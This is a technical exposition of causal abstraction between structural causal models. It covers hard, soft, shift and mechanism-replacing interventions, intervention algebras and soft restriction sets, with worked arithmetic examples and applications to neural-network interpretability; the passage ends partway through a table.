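# Causal abstraction under soft, shift and mechanism-replacing interventions

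## Causal models, hard interventions and abstraction

A causal abstraction is a simple causal model that agrees with a more detailed one about the effects of interventions. For example, a physicist can describe a litre of gas by the motions of its molecules, of which there are about 10²², or by its temperature and pressure alone. The second description is a causal abstraction of the first if heating the gas molecule by molecule and then computing temperature and pressure gives the same answer as reasoning about temperature and pressure from the start. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) gave the first formal definition of this agreement in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Zennaro (2022) reviewed later definitions in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* and found that they all share this requirement but differ in which maps between models they allow.

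The early definitions of causal abstraction cover only interventions that fix a variable at a value. Later work extends them to interventions that replace a causal mechanism or add to its output. It also applies the definitions to neural networks. Researchers try to explain a network's behaviour as a simple algorithm, and they sometimes change that behaviour by adding vectors to the network's internal activations.

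### Causal models and hard interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables and a mechanism for each one, which is a function that computes the variable's value from other variables and outside inputs. The outside inputs, called exogenous variables, stand for everything the model leaves unexplained. In an acyclic model, no variable influences itself, directly or through others, so the mechanisms determine every variable's value once the outside inputs are set. These values are the model's solution, written M(e) for a model M with outside inputs e. A state is any assignment of values to all the variables, including assignments the mechanisms could never produce. Probabilistic versions add a probability distribution over the outside inputs, which yields a distribution over states.

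Rubenstein and colleagues use the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. B₁ and B₂ record whether each bulb shines, and L records whether there is light in the room:

B₁ := E₁, B₂ := E₂, L := B₁ or B₂ or E₃

Each outside input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. E₃ can stand for daylight. If E₁ = 1 and the other two are 0, the solution is B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, L = 1.

A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of one or more variables with constants and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. Removing the first bulb is the hard intervention B₁ ← 0. B₁ no longer responds to E₁, but L still responds to B₁, so the room goes dark under the outside inputs above. Over all outside inputs, removing the first bulb lowers the probability of light from 7/8 to 3/4, and removing both bulbs lowers it to 1/2. The intervention L ← 0 would not change either bulb, because the bulbs' mechanisms do not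 depend on L. M[i](e) denotes the solution after an intervention i.

A model also comes with a set of admitted interventions. In this room a person can take out bulbs but can't reach the switch, and there are no curtains to draw, so the set contains B₁ ← 0, B₂ ← 0, both together, and the empty intervention, which changes nothing. The choice of set matters later because two models can agree on a few interventions but disagree once the set grows.

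### The consistency condition

Two functions connect a low-level model L to a high-level model H. The state map τ turns each low-level state into a high-level state. The intervention map ω assigns to each admitted low-level intervention its high-level counterpart. The models agree if, for every admitted intervention i and all outside inputs e,

τ(L[i](e)) = H[ω(i)](τᵤ(e))

where τᵤ translates the outside inputs. On the left, one intervenes on the detailed model, solves it and then simplifies the result. On the right, one translates the inputs and the intervention first and solves the simple model. This is the consistency condition, also called the commuting condition, because the order of intervening and simplifying makes no difference.

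Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The low-level model multiplies two integers:

X₁ := E₁, X₂ := E₂, X₃ := X₁ · X₂

The high-level model works with true and false:

Y₁ := U₁, Y₂ := U₂, Y₃ := Y₁ or Y₂

The state map replaces each integer with T (true) if it is even and F (false) if it is odd, and τᵤ does the same to the outside inputs. Y₃ then means "at least one factor is even", which is true exactly when the product of the integers is even.

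| Outside inputs | Low-level intervention | Low-level solution | After τ | High-level intervention | High-level solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | none | 3, 5, 15 | F, F, F | none | F, F, F |
| 3, 5 | X₂ ← 4 | 3, 4, 12 | F, T, T | Y₂ ← T | F, T, T |
| 3, 5 | X₂ ← 7 | 3, 7, 21 | F, F, F | Y₂ ← F | F, F, F |
| 2, 5 | X₃ ← 9 | 2, 5, 9 | T, F, F | Y₃ ← F | T, F, F |

The fourth and sixth columns match in every row. Fixing X₂ to 4, 6 or −10 corresponds to fixing Y₂ to true, since the high-level model keeps only parity. In the last row, the intervention sets the product to 9 even though its factors are 2 and 5, and the high-level intervention likewise sets Y₃ regardless of Y₁ and Y₂.

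Cholesterol research provides an example where the condition fails. Experimenters once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, while others found that it increased the disease. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 gives the same total of 200 as setting them to 130 and 70, but a different risk of disease. A high-level model that contains only the total must predict the same risk for both interventions, whatever ω is chosen.

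### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

Rubenstein and colleagues stated their version of the condition for probability distributions. A high-level model is an exact transformation of a low-level one under τ if there is an ω such that, for every admitted low-level intervention i, applying τ to the low-level distribution after i gives the high-level distribution after ω(i). They also require ω to reach every admitted high-level intervention and to preserve the order in which one intervention precedes another if the second fixes every variable the first fixes, at the same values, and possibly others.

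The order requirement excludes some matches that are otherwise perfect. Suppose X₁ is always 1, X₂ varies, and the high-level variable Y₁ is their sum. Fixing X₂ to 0 makes Y₁ equal to 1, and fixing X₁ to 0 as well makes Y₁ equal to 0. The second low-level intervention extends the first, but their high-level counterparts, Y₁ ← 1 and Y₁ ← 0, set the same variable to different values, so neither can extend the other.

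Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern thought the definition was too permissive even with this safeguard. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), they take two completely unrelated models, give each a single possible setting of its outside inputs, and allow only the empty intervention. Each model then has one possible state, and a state map that sends everything to the other model's one possible state makes each an exact transformation of the other. This match depends entirely on the probability distributions, so their first remedy is to require a match for every distribution over the low-level inputs. They prove that this requirement is equivalent to the consistency condition above, which must hold for each setting of the outside inputs separately.

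That remedy does not rule out a second example. In one model, X₁ causes X₂, with X₁ := U₁ and X₂ := X₁. In the other, neither variable affects the other, with X₁ := U₁ and X₂ := U₂. The first model allows only interventions that set X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. If τ is the identity and ω maps X₁ ← x to the joint intervention X₁ ← x, X₂ ← x, then both models end in the state (x, x) for x = 0 or 1. Each therefore passes as an abstraction of the other, although only one contains a causal link. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a related case in which a high-level model loses a causal relationship but remains an exact transformation under the same state map.

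The problem arises because ω can be chosen freely. If τ leaves every state unchanged, an intervention on X₁ alone should correspond to an intervention on X₁ alone. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ using restriction sets. The restriction set of a hard intervention contains all states in which the intervened variables have the values it assigns. To find ω(i) for a low-level intervention i, they apply τ to every state in its restriction set. If the resulting set of high-level states is the restriction set of a high-level hard intervention, that intervention is ω(i). There is at most one such intervention, and if there is none, ω(i) is undefined.

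For X₂ ← 4 in the multiplication model, the restriction set contains every triple of integers with 4 in the middle. τ maps these to all triples of truth values with T in the middle, which form the restriction set of Y₂ ← T. This calculation ignores the mechanisms, so the first restriction set includes (3, 4, 11) as well as (3, 4, 12), although 3 times 4 is not 11. In the example with two mismatched models, the restriction set of X₁ ← 1 is {(1, 0), (1, 1)}, while that of the joint intervention is {(1, 1)}, which rules out the unwanted ω.

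A τ-abstraction is a pair of models that satisfies the consistency condition with ω computed in this way. Beckers and Halpern also require that τ and τᵤ reach every high-level state and input, respectively. Otherwise, the high-level model could contain variables with no low-level counterpart, making it the more detailed of the two. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which they wrote with Frederick Eberhardt, adopts this stricter notion and describes exact transformation as "arguably too flexible".

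Restriction sets supply a candidate for ω, but this candidate can still fail the consistency condition. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object by its velocity, height and mass at the low level, and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. Setting the mass to 2 leaves every pair of energies possible, since velocity and height can still vary, so the restriction sets pair this intervention with the empty high-level intervention. But if the object's mass, velocity and height all start at 1, the change raises its kinetic energy from 0.5 to 1 and its potential energy from 9.81 to 19.62, while the high-level model without an intervention predicts no change. Beckers and Halpern restore consistency by no longer admitting interventions on mass alone. The abstraction then excludes an ordinary physical change that doubles both energies without setting either to a fixed value.

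### Alignments and constructive abstraction

In most applications, each high-level variable summarises a group of low-level ones. An alignment assigns each high-level variable a non-empty group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups. Low-level variables outside every group are ignored. The alignment also gives each high-level variable a function that computes its value from the values in its group. Together, these functions make up τ, and restriction sets then give ω. If τ and ω satisfy the consistency condition, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the low-level one. Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction strong if every high-level hard intervention also has a low-level counterpart.

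Their voting example shows which interventions an alignment can translate. A campaign may run either or both of two advertisements, and 99 voters then vote for or against a proposition. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, the number of votes in favour within each of three groups of 33, and the winner. Fixing all 33 votes in the first group, with 20 in favour, corresponds to fixing that group's total at 20. Fixing only one voter's vote in favour has no high-level counterpart, because the group's total could still be anything from 1 to 33, whereas a hard intervention would fix it at a single value.

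Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, every strong τ-abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents strong τ-abstractions that are not constructive, so the conjecture can be true only if its technical conditions exclude them.

Overlapping groups matter especially for neural networks. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note that the features interpretability researchers look for are usually spread over many units, and that the same units take part in several features. To avoid the overlap, they first describe the activations in new coordinates, for example by a rotation, which loses no information, and then form non-overlapping groups from these.

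### Neural networks as causal models

A neural network is a causal model whose mechanisms are all known. Its variables are the activations, the numbers that its units output during a run. In a simple network, a unit's mechanism takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and replaces a negative result with zero. The weights are part of the mechanisms, not variables. Geiger and colleagues use no separate outside inputs and treat feeding an input to the network as a hard intervention on its input units.

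In Geiger and colleagues' worked example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is true if both pairs match or if neither does. The high-level model computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁), whether the second pair matches (Y₂), and whether Y₁ equals Y₂. The low-level model is a small network with hand-set weights. Four units in its first hidden layer form the group for Y₁, and the other four form the group for Y₂. The state map assigns truth values only to activation patterns that some input produces in these groups, and is undefined for all others.

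An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, runs a network on one input, the base, while setting some of its activations to their values on another input, the source. For example, suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is false. The source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, whose first pair does not match. Copying the four Y₁ activations from the source run into the base run corresponds to setting Y₁ to false in the high-level model. Neither pair then matches in that model, so it predicts that the output changes to true, as the network's output does. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, and therefore 6,561 combinations of a base and one source and 531,441 of a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues provide code that verifies the consistency condition for this network and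 alignment.

An interchange intervention is a hard intervention, because the copied activations keep their new values whatever the base input is. Many changes to real systems do not fix a value in this way. A force on a moving body adds to its acceleration while gravity still acts, and a drug that lowers blood pressure still lets it rise and fall with exercise. Massidda and colleagues give the example of increasing the weights in a neural network, which changes how the network computes its activations without fixing any of them. Activation steering adds the same vector to the activations on every input, so they still depend on the input. Such changes are called soft interventions when they replace a mechanism with another function, and shift interventions when they add a fixed amount to its output. Beckers and Halpern's restriction sets require a fixed value, which these changes do not provide.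 Can such a low-level change still have a definite high-level counterpart, and does the consistency condition still determine it?

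## Kinds of intervention and how they combine

An intervention can replace a mechanism or modify the existing one. The two operations often produce the same model when applied once, but they produce different models when applied a second time or after another intervention.

### Four kinds of intervention

Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, uses a chain of three variables in which A causes B and B causes C:

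A := U₁, B := A + U₂, C := 2B

With outside inputs U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 2, the solution is A = 1, B = 3, C = 6. The mechanism of B is the function F(v, e) = A + U₂, which computes the value of B from a state v and outside inputs e. Each intervention below replaces F with a new function F′ and leaves the mechanisms of A and C unchanged.

A hard intervention sets F′(v, e) = b for a constant b.

A soft intervention sets F′(v, e) = g(v, e), where g is any function the researcher chooses. Massidda and colleagues also require g to have the same kinds of input and output as the old function, so that an integer variable stays an integer variable, and to add no new causes. One variable causes another if changing it alone can change the output of the other's mechanism.

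A shift intervention sets F′(v, e) = F(v, e) + δ, where δ is a fixed amount. This requires values that can be added and a range that contains the sums. *Causal Structure Learning* (Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen, 2017) also lets the added amount be random. Its example is a substance that amplifies the concentration of a molecule in a cell by a fixed factor. This multiplies the concentration, but it is a shift in a model that records the logarithm of the concentration, where doubling always adds log 2.

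A mechanism transformation sets F′ = T(F), where T is a rule that takes a mechanism and returns a mechanism. For example, T might double the mechanism's output. Geiger and colleagues call these operations interventionals, and they can target several variables at once. In the most general case, an interventional is any operation on models with a given set of variables (*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, 2025).

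| Intervention on B | New mechanism | A, B, C if U₁ = 1 | A, B, C if U₁ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A + U₂ | 1, 3, 6 | 4, 6, 12 |
| hard: install 7 | 7 | 1, 7, 14 | 4, 7, 14 |
| soft: install 4A | 4A | 1, 4, 8 | 4, 16, 32 |
| shift: add 5 | A + U₂ + 5 | 1, 8, 16 | 4, 11, 22 |
| transformation: double | 2(A + U₂) | 1, 6, 12 | 4, 12, 24 |

U₂ is 2 throughout. Only under the hard intervention does B ignore the change in U₁.

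Every hard intervention is a soft intervention whose function is constant. Every soft intervention is a mechanism transformation whose rule returns the same function for every old mechanism. Neither statement holds in reverse. Installing 4A is soft but not hard, and doubling is a transformation but not a soft intervention, because its result depends on the old mechanism. Doubling gives 2(A + U₂) in this model, but it would give 14 in a model where B is always 7.

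A shift leaves its target with the same causes as before, because adding δ to every output doesn't change whether two inputs give the same output. A shift can therefore match a hard intervention only when the old mechanism was already constant.

On any one model, a mechanism transformation has the same effect as some soft intervention in the broad sense, because T(F) is a function and a researcher who knows F can compute T(F) and substitute it for F. Transformations' greater generality matters only when the mechanism they act on can vary, as it does when one intervention follows another.

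### Structural and parametric interventions

The distinction between cutting a variable off from its causes and changing how it responds to them predates the theory of causal abstraction. In *Interventions and Causal Inference* (2007), Eberhardt and Scheines asked how many experiments it takes to find out which variables cause which. Most of the literature assumed that experimenters assign values at random, as in a drug trial where a coin toss decides who receives the drug, so the patient's age has no influence on the treatment. Eberhardt and Scheines call this a structural intervention because it removes arrows from the causal graph. It replaces P(X | causes of X) with P(X | I = on), where I is a switch that represents the experimenter's decision. Fixing X at a single value is the special case without randomness.

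A parametric intervention replaces P(X | causes of X) with P(X | causes of X, I = on). X still depends on its causes, but in a different way. For example, if an experimenter adds $10,000 a year to each person's income, education and parental income still affect how much each person earns. An experimenter can't add to a variable with only two values, but can invert its probabilities, so that whatever made a "yes" likely now makes a "no" likely.

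Sometimes a parametric intervention is the only option. Assigning incomes at random would be very expensive, and giving some people too little to live on would be unethical. Eberhardt and Scheines also cite the philosopher John Campbell, who argued that nobody can perform a structural intervention on a mental state. One can bring a person to believe something, but the belief will still depend on their earlier beliefs and experiences.

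Parametric interventions also combine better within one experiment. If a researcher fixes both A and B in the chain above, the fixed value of B blocks A's influence on C. If the researcher instead adds 1 to A and 5 to B, both changes contribute to C, which rises by 2 × (1 + 5) = 12. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023) uses shifts for this reason, to study the simultaneous influence of many low-level variables on a target.

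Eberhardt and Scheines quantified this advantage for N variables with no unmeasured common causes. If each experiment intervenes on one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case necessary, with either kind of intervention. If each experiment can intervene on many variables, structural interventions need up to log₂(N) + 1 experiments, but parametric interventions need only one. For eight variables, the numbers are seven, four and one. However, the single experiment requires more statistical tests and larger samples, and it can fail when there are unmeasured common causes, because a parametric intervention does not remove their influence as randomisation does.

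### What "soft" covers

Eberhardt and Scheines call structural interventions "hard" and parametric interventions "soft", which makes the two classes exclusive. *Algebraic geometry of discrete interventional models* (2020) likewise calls an intervention soft only if it is not hard. Massidda and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues count hard interventions as a special case of soft ones, so their theorems about soft interventions also cover hard ones.

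The two groups disagree about new causes. Massidda and colleagues forbid them, while under the definition of Geiger and colleagues the new function may depend on any variable in the model, even on its own target. A two-variable model from their paper shows what can happen. X takes whole-number values from 0 to 9, and Y is true or false:

X := 0, Y := [X > 5]

The square brackets stand for the truth value of the statement inside them. The only solution is X = 0 with Y false. Now let X be 6 if Y is true and 0 if Y is false, and let Y be true exactly when X is at most 5. X now depends on Y, which was not one of its causes before, and the model has no solution. If Y is true, X is 6, which makes Y false. If Y is false, X is 0, which makes Y true. If only X's mechanism is replaced and Y keeps its original one, the model has two solutions, X = 6 with Y true and X = 0 with Y false.

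Under the stricter definition, an intervention adds no causes, so it adds no arrows to the causal graph. It therefore cannot create a loop in an acyclic model, which keeps exactly one solution for each setting of the outside inputs. Geiger and colleagues allow loops and compare sets of solutions, which may be empty or contain several states.

The meaning of "parametric" has also changed. Eberhardt and Scheines call an intervention parametric if the target still depends on its causes afterwards, whether or not the experimenter built the new mechanism from the old one. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) uses the word for interventions that transform the old mechanism.

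### Replacing a mechanism and negating it

Geiger and colleagues use the same two variables to distinguish replacing a mechanism from transforming it. The starting mechanism is again Y := [X > 5], and there are two ways to reverse Y. A soft intervention installs the function [X ≤ 5], while a mechanism transformation negates whatever mechanism Y has. Both produce the same model here because "not more than 5" means "at most 5", so no later intervention on X can distinguish them.

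The two interventions differ when applied a second time. Installing [X ≤ 5] again changes nothing, whereas negating [X ≤ 5] restores [X > 5] and therefore the original model.

The difference is like that between assigning a value and updating one in a program. Running "set x to 8" repeatedly has the same result as running it once, but each run of "add 5 to x" changes x again. A full description of an intervention must therefore cover its effect on every model it could be applied to, not only the current one.

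### Two laws of hard interventions

Hard interventions behave like assignments. Write i ∘ j for performing i first and then j, which is the order Geiger and colleagues use. Two laws hold for hard interventions on single variables:

1. If i and j target different variables, then i ∘ j = j ∘ i.
2. If i and j target the same variable, then i ∘ j = j.

Under the first law, which Geiger and colleagues call commutativity, setting A to 2 and then B to 7 gives the same model as setting B first. This holds even though A causes B, because the two interventions act on separate mechanisms. Under the second, which they call left-annihilativity, setting B to 7 and then to 1 gives the same model as just setting it to 1.

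Makhija proves a single statement that contains both. Any sequence of hard interventions equals one hard intervention that targets every variable in the sequence and gives each the last value assigned to it. It follows that repeating a hard intervention changes nothing. The resulting models have the same graphs and mechanisms, not only the same solutions. Makhija verified the proofs with the proof checker Lean.

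This yields a standard form for any sequence of hard interventions. We delete every step whose target appears again later, then sort the remaining steps by variable. For example, the sequence B ← 7, A ← 2, B ← 1, C ← 0, A ← 3 becomes B ← 1, C ← 0, A ← 3 after deletion and A ← 3, B ← 1, C ← 0 after sorting. Two sequences of hard interventions have the same effect on all models exactly when they have the same standard form.

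### Intervention algebras

Geiger and colleagues ask which other classes of intervention combine in this way. They define an intervention algebra as a set of operations that can be paired one-to-one with the hard interventions on some set of variables, so that combining two operations always corresponds to combining their partners. These variables need not be the model's own. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes the property as a kind of modularity, in which one can perform one intervention without disturbing the results of others.

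Geiger and colleagues prove in Theorem 20 that the two laws are sufficient to define an intervention algebra from a collection of labels when we know only which labels share a target. The elements of the algebra are all finite sequences of labels, with two sequences treated as equal if the two laws turn one into the other. The proof constructs a variable from each group of labels with a common target, and the labels in the group become its possible values. A sequence in standard form then names at most one value for each variable, exactly as a hard intervention does.

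Theorem 21 extends the result to soft interventions. Any collection of soft interventions that each replace one mechanism forms an intervention algebra once it also includes everything that results from performing several of them in a row. Both laws hold because the new function does not depend on the function it replaces. For example, replacing the mechanism of B with 4A and then with A² leaves A², just as setting B to 7 and then to 1 leaves 1.

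Mechanism-replacing interventions can also be paired with hard interventions. For each variable X, we introduce a variable X* whose possible values are the functions available for X. Replacing the mechanism of X with a function g then corresponds to the hard intervention X* ← g. If the only replacements available for B are 4A and A², then B* has two values.

Mechanism transformations do not form an intervention algebra in general. The counterexample in Remark 22 has one variable with values 0 and 1, and a rule that turns the mechanism F into 1 − F. Applying this rule twice gives back F, but the second law requires that applying it twice have the same effect as applying it once.

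Some classes of transformation do obey the laws, however. Suppose a variable takes whole-number values, and each intervention fixes one digit of the value that the variable's mechanism computes. If the old mechanism gives 274, fixing the tens digit at 9 gives 294. Fixing it at 1 afterwards gives 214, the same result as fixing it at 1 from the start. Fixing the units digit at 0 has the same effect whether it comes before or after fixing the tens digit. Each digit behaves like a separate variable with ten values, and the unfixed digits still respond to the variable's causes. These interventions depend on the old mechanism, but each one erases the previous value of the digit it fixes.

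An intervention algebra cannot contain a reversible operation that changes anything. Applying any operation in the algebra twice has the same effect as applying it once. If the operation can also be undone, undoing one application in each case shows that applying it once has the same effect as not applying it at all. Intervention algebras therefore exclude negation, which is undone by negating again, and adding 5, which is undone by subtracting 5.

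The restriction has consequences for abstraction, because Geiger and colleagues state their consistency condition for mechanism transformations only for classes that form intervention algebras.

### Two readings of a shift

Shifts satisfy the first law, since adding to A and adding to B involve separate mechanisms, but they violate the second. Shifting a mechanism F by a and then by b gives F + a + b, whereas the second law requires F + b. The two are equal only if a is 0.

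This result depends on treating a shift as the rule "add δ to whatever mechanism is in place". One can instead compute f + δ once from the original mechanism f and install it as a fixed replacement. The shift is then an ordinary soft intervention, and Theorem 21 applies. The formula F′ = F + δ fits both readings, and a single application gives the same result under either. In the chain, where the original mechanism of B is A + U₂, the two readings differ as follows.

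| Interventions on B, in order | Fixed replacement | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| add 5 | A + U₂ + 5 | A + U₂ + 5 |
| add 5, add 5 | A + U₂ + 5 | A + U₂ + 10 |
| add 5, add 3 | A + U₂ + 3 | A + U₂ + 8 |
| add 5, subtract 5 | A + U₂ − 5 | A + U₂ |
| set to 7, add 5 | A + U₂ + 5 | 12 |
| add 5, set to 7 | 7 | 7 |

A shift treated as a fixed replacement is like turning a dial to a stated mark, so only the last setting counts. Treated as a rule, it is like turning the dial up by a stated amount from wherever it stands. In the fifth row, a hard intervention has already cut B off from A. The fixed replacement reconnects them because it restores the original mechanism along with the added 5, while the rule adds 5 to the constant set by the hard intervention and leaves B cut off.

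The choice also affects the ordering of interventions that maps between models must preserve. Geiger and colleagues generalise this ordering by defining i to precede j if performing i after j changes nothing. For hard interventions, this is the order that Rubenstein and colleagues use. A fixed replacement precedes itself, as any element of an ordering should, but the rule "add 5" does not, because adding 5 a second time changes the value again.

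The right reading depends on the procedure being modelled. Two separate pay rises of $10,000 raise income by $20,000, so a rule is the better description. A fixed replacement suits a thermostat offset that a technician sets to 2 degrees twice, because the offset is still 2 degrees after the second setting.

Biologists who study combined treatments often rely on the additive reading. In *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025) represent a cell's state by a list of hidden numbers and assume that each genetic change adds its own vector to them. The effect of two changes is then the sum of their vectors, so the model can make predictions about untried pairs. One test used about 88,600 leukaemia cells with 236 different genetic activations, 131 of which activated two genes at once. The method predicted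 the effects of unseen pairs better than earlier deep-learning methods, and about as well as a version that adds the effects directly in the measured data. The assumption is useful for prediction, but these results do not show that the cells' underlying mechanisms combine additively.

### How a shift travels downstream

A shift changes one mechanism directly, and the variables downstream change in response. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, give an example that reduces to three variables:

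H := E₁, X := H + E₂, Y := X + 2H + E₃

Adding 1.8 to the mechanism of X raises X and Y by 1.8 each and does not change H. Adding 1.8 to the mechanism of H also raises X by 1.8, but it raises Y by 5.4, of which 1.8 comes through X and 3.6 comes directly from H. These amounts are the same for all values of the outside inputs. With both shifts, Y rises by 1.8 + 5.4 = 7.2.

The same holds in every linear system with a unique solution. Collect the variables in a vector Z, the outside inputs in e, the coefficients in a matrix K and the shifts in a vector a. The shifted system is

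Z = KZ + e + a

and its solution is

Z = (I − K)⁻¹e + (I − K)⁻¹a

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the solution without the shift. The second does not contain e, so the shift moves the variables by the same vector, (I − K)⁻¹a, in every case. In an acyclic system, (I − K)⁻¹ equals I + K + K² + … with finitely many terms. I accounts for the shift itself, K for its effects along single arrows, K² for its effects along paths of two arrows, and so on. The 5.4 above is the sum of a one-arrow path from H to Y and a two-arrow path through X.

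von Kügelgen and colleagues prove this correspondence between shifted mechanisms and shifted variables, and it also covers systems with loops in which feedback dies out. In such systems even the target can move by more than δ. Suppose X := 0.5Y + E₁ and Y := 0.5X + E₂, and add 3 to the mechanism of X. X rises by 4 and Y by 2, because part of the rise in X returns to it through Y. The δ in a shift intervention is an amount added to a mechanism's output for given inputs, and it equals the change in the variable only if the shift does not also alter those inputs.

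Non-linear systems behave differently from linear ones. An example is a network unit that replaces negative values with zero, Y := max(0, X), when an intervention adds 2 to the mechanism of X.

| X before | X after | Y before | Y after | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

X changes by 2 in every row, but Y changes by 0, 1 or 2 depending on X's starting value. Adding a constant to Y's own mechanism therefore could not reproduce the effect on Y.

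von Kügelgen and colleagues explain the general case for systems in which each outside input is added to a mechanism's output. Let g be the function that takes the outside inputs to the solution, so that z = g(e). To find the state after a shift a, recover the outside inputs from the old state, add a, and solve again:

z′ = g(g⁻¹(z) + a)

If g is linear, this equals z + g(a), so the change g(a) is the same for every z. Otherwise, the change generally depends on z.

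A shift of the hidden numbers can even become a scaling or a rotation of the observed ones. In one of their simulations, two hidden numbers z₁ and z₂ produce a point in the plane with coordinates e^z₁ cos z₂ and e^z₁ sin z₂, where e is here the constant 2.718…. Adding 1 to z₁ multiplies the point's distance from the origin by about 2.72, so a point at distance 1 moves by 1.72 and a point at distance 10 moves by 17.2. Adding a fixed amount to z₂ rotates the point around the origin. Likewise, the same steering vector in a neural network can move the activations in later layers by different amounts on different inputs.

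## Extending the consistency condition to replaced mechanisms

Beckers and Halpern's restriction sets depend on the fixed values that a hard intervention assigns. For a replaced mechanism, Massidda and colleagues use all the values that the new mechanism can output. Their extension gives each low-level intervention a single high-level counterpart as long as every high-level intervention is hard. If high-level interventions can also be soft, one low-level intervention may have several counterparts. The condition that Massidda and colleagues add to prevent this also rules out some models whose results match under every hard intervention.

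### Soft restriction sets

The soft restriction set of an intervention contains every state in which the intervened variables have values that their new mechanisms can output. The other variables can have any values. A hard intervention installs a mechanism with only one possible output, so its soft restriction set is the same as the restriction set defined earlier.

In the multiplication model, where X₃ := X₁ · X₂, suppose a soft intervention replaces X₂ := E₂ with X₂ := 2E₂. The new mechanism can output any even integer but no odd one, so the soft restriction set contains exactly the triples whose second entry is even. It includes both (3, 10, 30) and (3, 10, 7), because the definition does not use the mechanism of X₃. It excludes (3, 5, 15) because 5 is odd.

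The soft restriction set contains the possible values but not which causes produce them. The replacements 2E₂, −2E₂ and 2E₂ + 2, for example, all have the same set. If X₂ is an integer variable, E₂ + δ can be any integer whatever δ is, so every shift of X₂ has the same soft restriction set as the empty intervention, namely the set of all states. Only the consistency condition can distinguish shifts that have different effects in the high-level model. That model records only whether each number is even, so adding 2 to X₂ changes nothing there, while adding 1 turns true into false and false into true.

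Massidda and colleagues also use the sets to order interventions, with i preceding j if the soft restriction set of i contains that of j. For hard interventions, this matches the order of Rubenstein and colleagues. For soft interventions, it differs from the order of Geiger and colleagues, in which i precedes j if performing i after j changes nothing. Replacing X₂ with 2E₂ precedes X₂ ← 4 in Massidda and colleagues' order, because 4 is even. It does not in Geiger and colleagues' order, because installing 2E₂ after setting X₂ to 4 makes X₂ depend on E₂ again. Massidda and colleagues call their relation a partial order, but replacing X₂ with 2E₂ and replacing it with −2E₂ precede each other, which two different elements of a partial order cannot do.

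### Low soft abstraction

A high-level model H is a low soft abstraction of a low-level model L if some intervention map ω gives every admitted low-level intervention i a counterpart, reaches every admitted high-level intervention, and meets two conditions:

1. Applying τ to every state in the soft restriction set of i gives the soft restriction set of ω(i).
2. The consistency condition holds: τ(L[i](e)) = H[ω(i)](τᵤ(e)) for all outside inputs e.

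As in τ-abstraction, τ and τᵤ must reach every high-level state and input.

In the first example of Massidda and colleagues, the low-level intervention is again the replacement of X₂ with 2E₂. The high-level model is still the one with Y₃ := Y₁ or Y₂, where T stands for even and F for odd. Applying τ to the soft restriction set gives the restriction set of Y₂ ← T and of no other hard intervention. The consistency condition holds as well:

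| E₁, E₂ | Low-level solution with X₂ ← 2E₂ | After τ | High-level solution with Y₂ ← T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 3, 10, 30 | F, T, T | F, T, T |
| 3, 4 | 3, 8, 24 | F, T, T | F, T, T |
| 2, 5 | 2, 10, 20 | T, T, T | T, T, T |
| 2, 4 | 2, 8, 16 | T, T, T | T, T, T |

The rows cover every combination of odd and even inputs. In general, the low-level solution is (E₁, 2E₂, 2E₁E₂), whose last two numbers are always even. (The derivation in the paper gives the last number as E₁E₂, a slip that does not affect the conclusion.)

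The intervention is therefore soft at the low level and hard at the high level. The size of X₂ still depends on E₂, but τ discards size. The same happens with any replacement whose outputs are all even or all odd. For example, X₂ ← 2E₂ + 1 corresponds to Y₂ ← F.

Massidda and colleagues prove that if all admitted high-level interventions are hard, ω is unique, preserves the ordering of interventions and maps the empty intervention to the empty intervention. Uniqueness follows from the first condition because no two hard interventions have the same restriction set. If the low-level interventions are also hard, the definition reduces to τ-abstraction.

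However, many low-level interventions do not correspond to any hard intervention on the high-level model. For example, adding 1 to X₂ corresponds to replacing the mechanism of Y₂ with "not U₂", which still depends on U₂. To cover such cases, the high-level model must allow soft interventions.

### Two counterparts for one intervention

The second example changes the mechanism of X₂ and, to match, that of Y₂:

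X₁ := E₁, X₂ := E₂ · (X₁ + 1), X₃ := X₁ · X₂

Y₁ := U₁, Y₂ := U₂ or not Y₁, Y₃ := Y₁ or Y₂

The state map is the same as before. If X₁ is odd, then X₁ + 1 is even and so is X₂. X₁ and X₂ are therefore never both odd, and Y₁ and Y₂ are never both false.

Now replace the mechanism of X₃ with X₁ + X₂. A sum of two integers is even exactly when both are even or both are odd, so the natural counterpart is Y₃ ← [Y₁ = Y₂], where the brackets again stand for the truth value of the statement inside. But Y₃ ← (Y₁ and Y₂) passes the test as well:

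| E₁, E₂ | X₁, X₂, X₃ | After τ | [Y₁ = Y₂] | Y₁ and Y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
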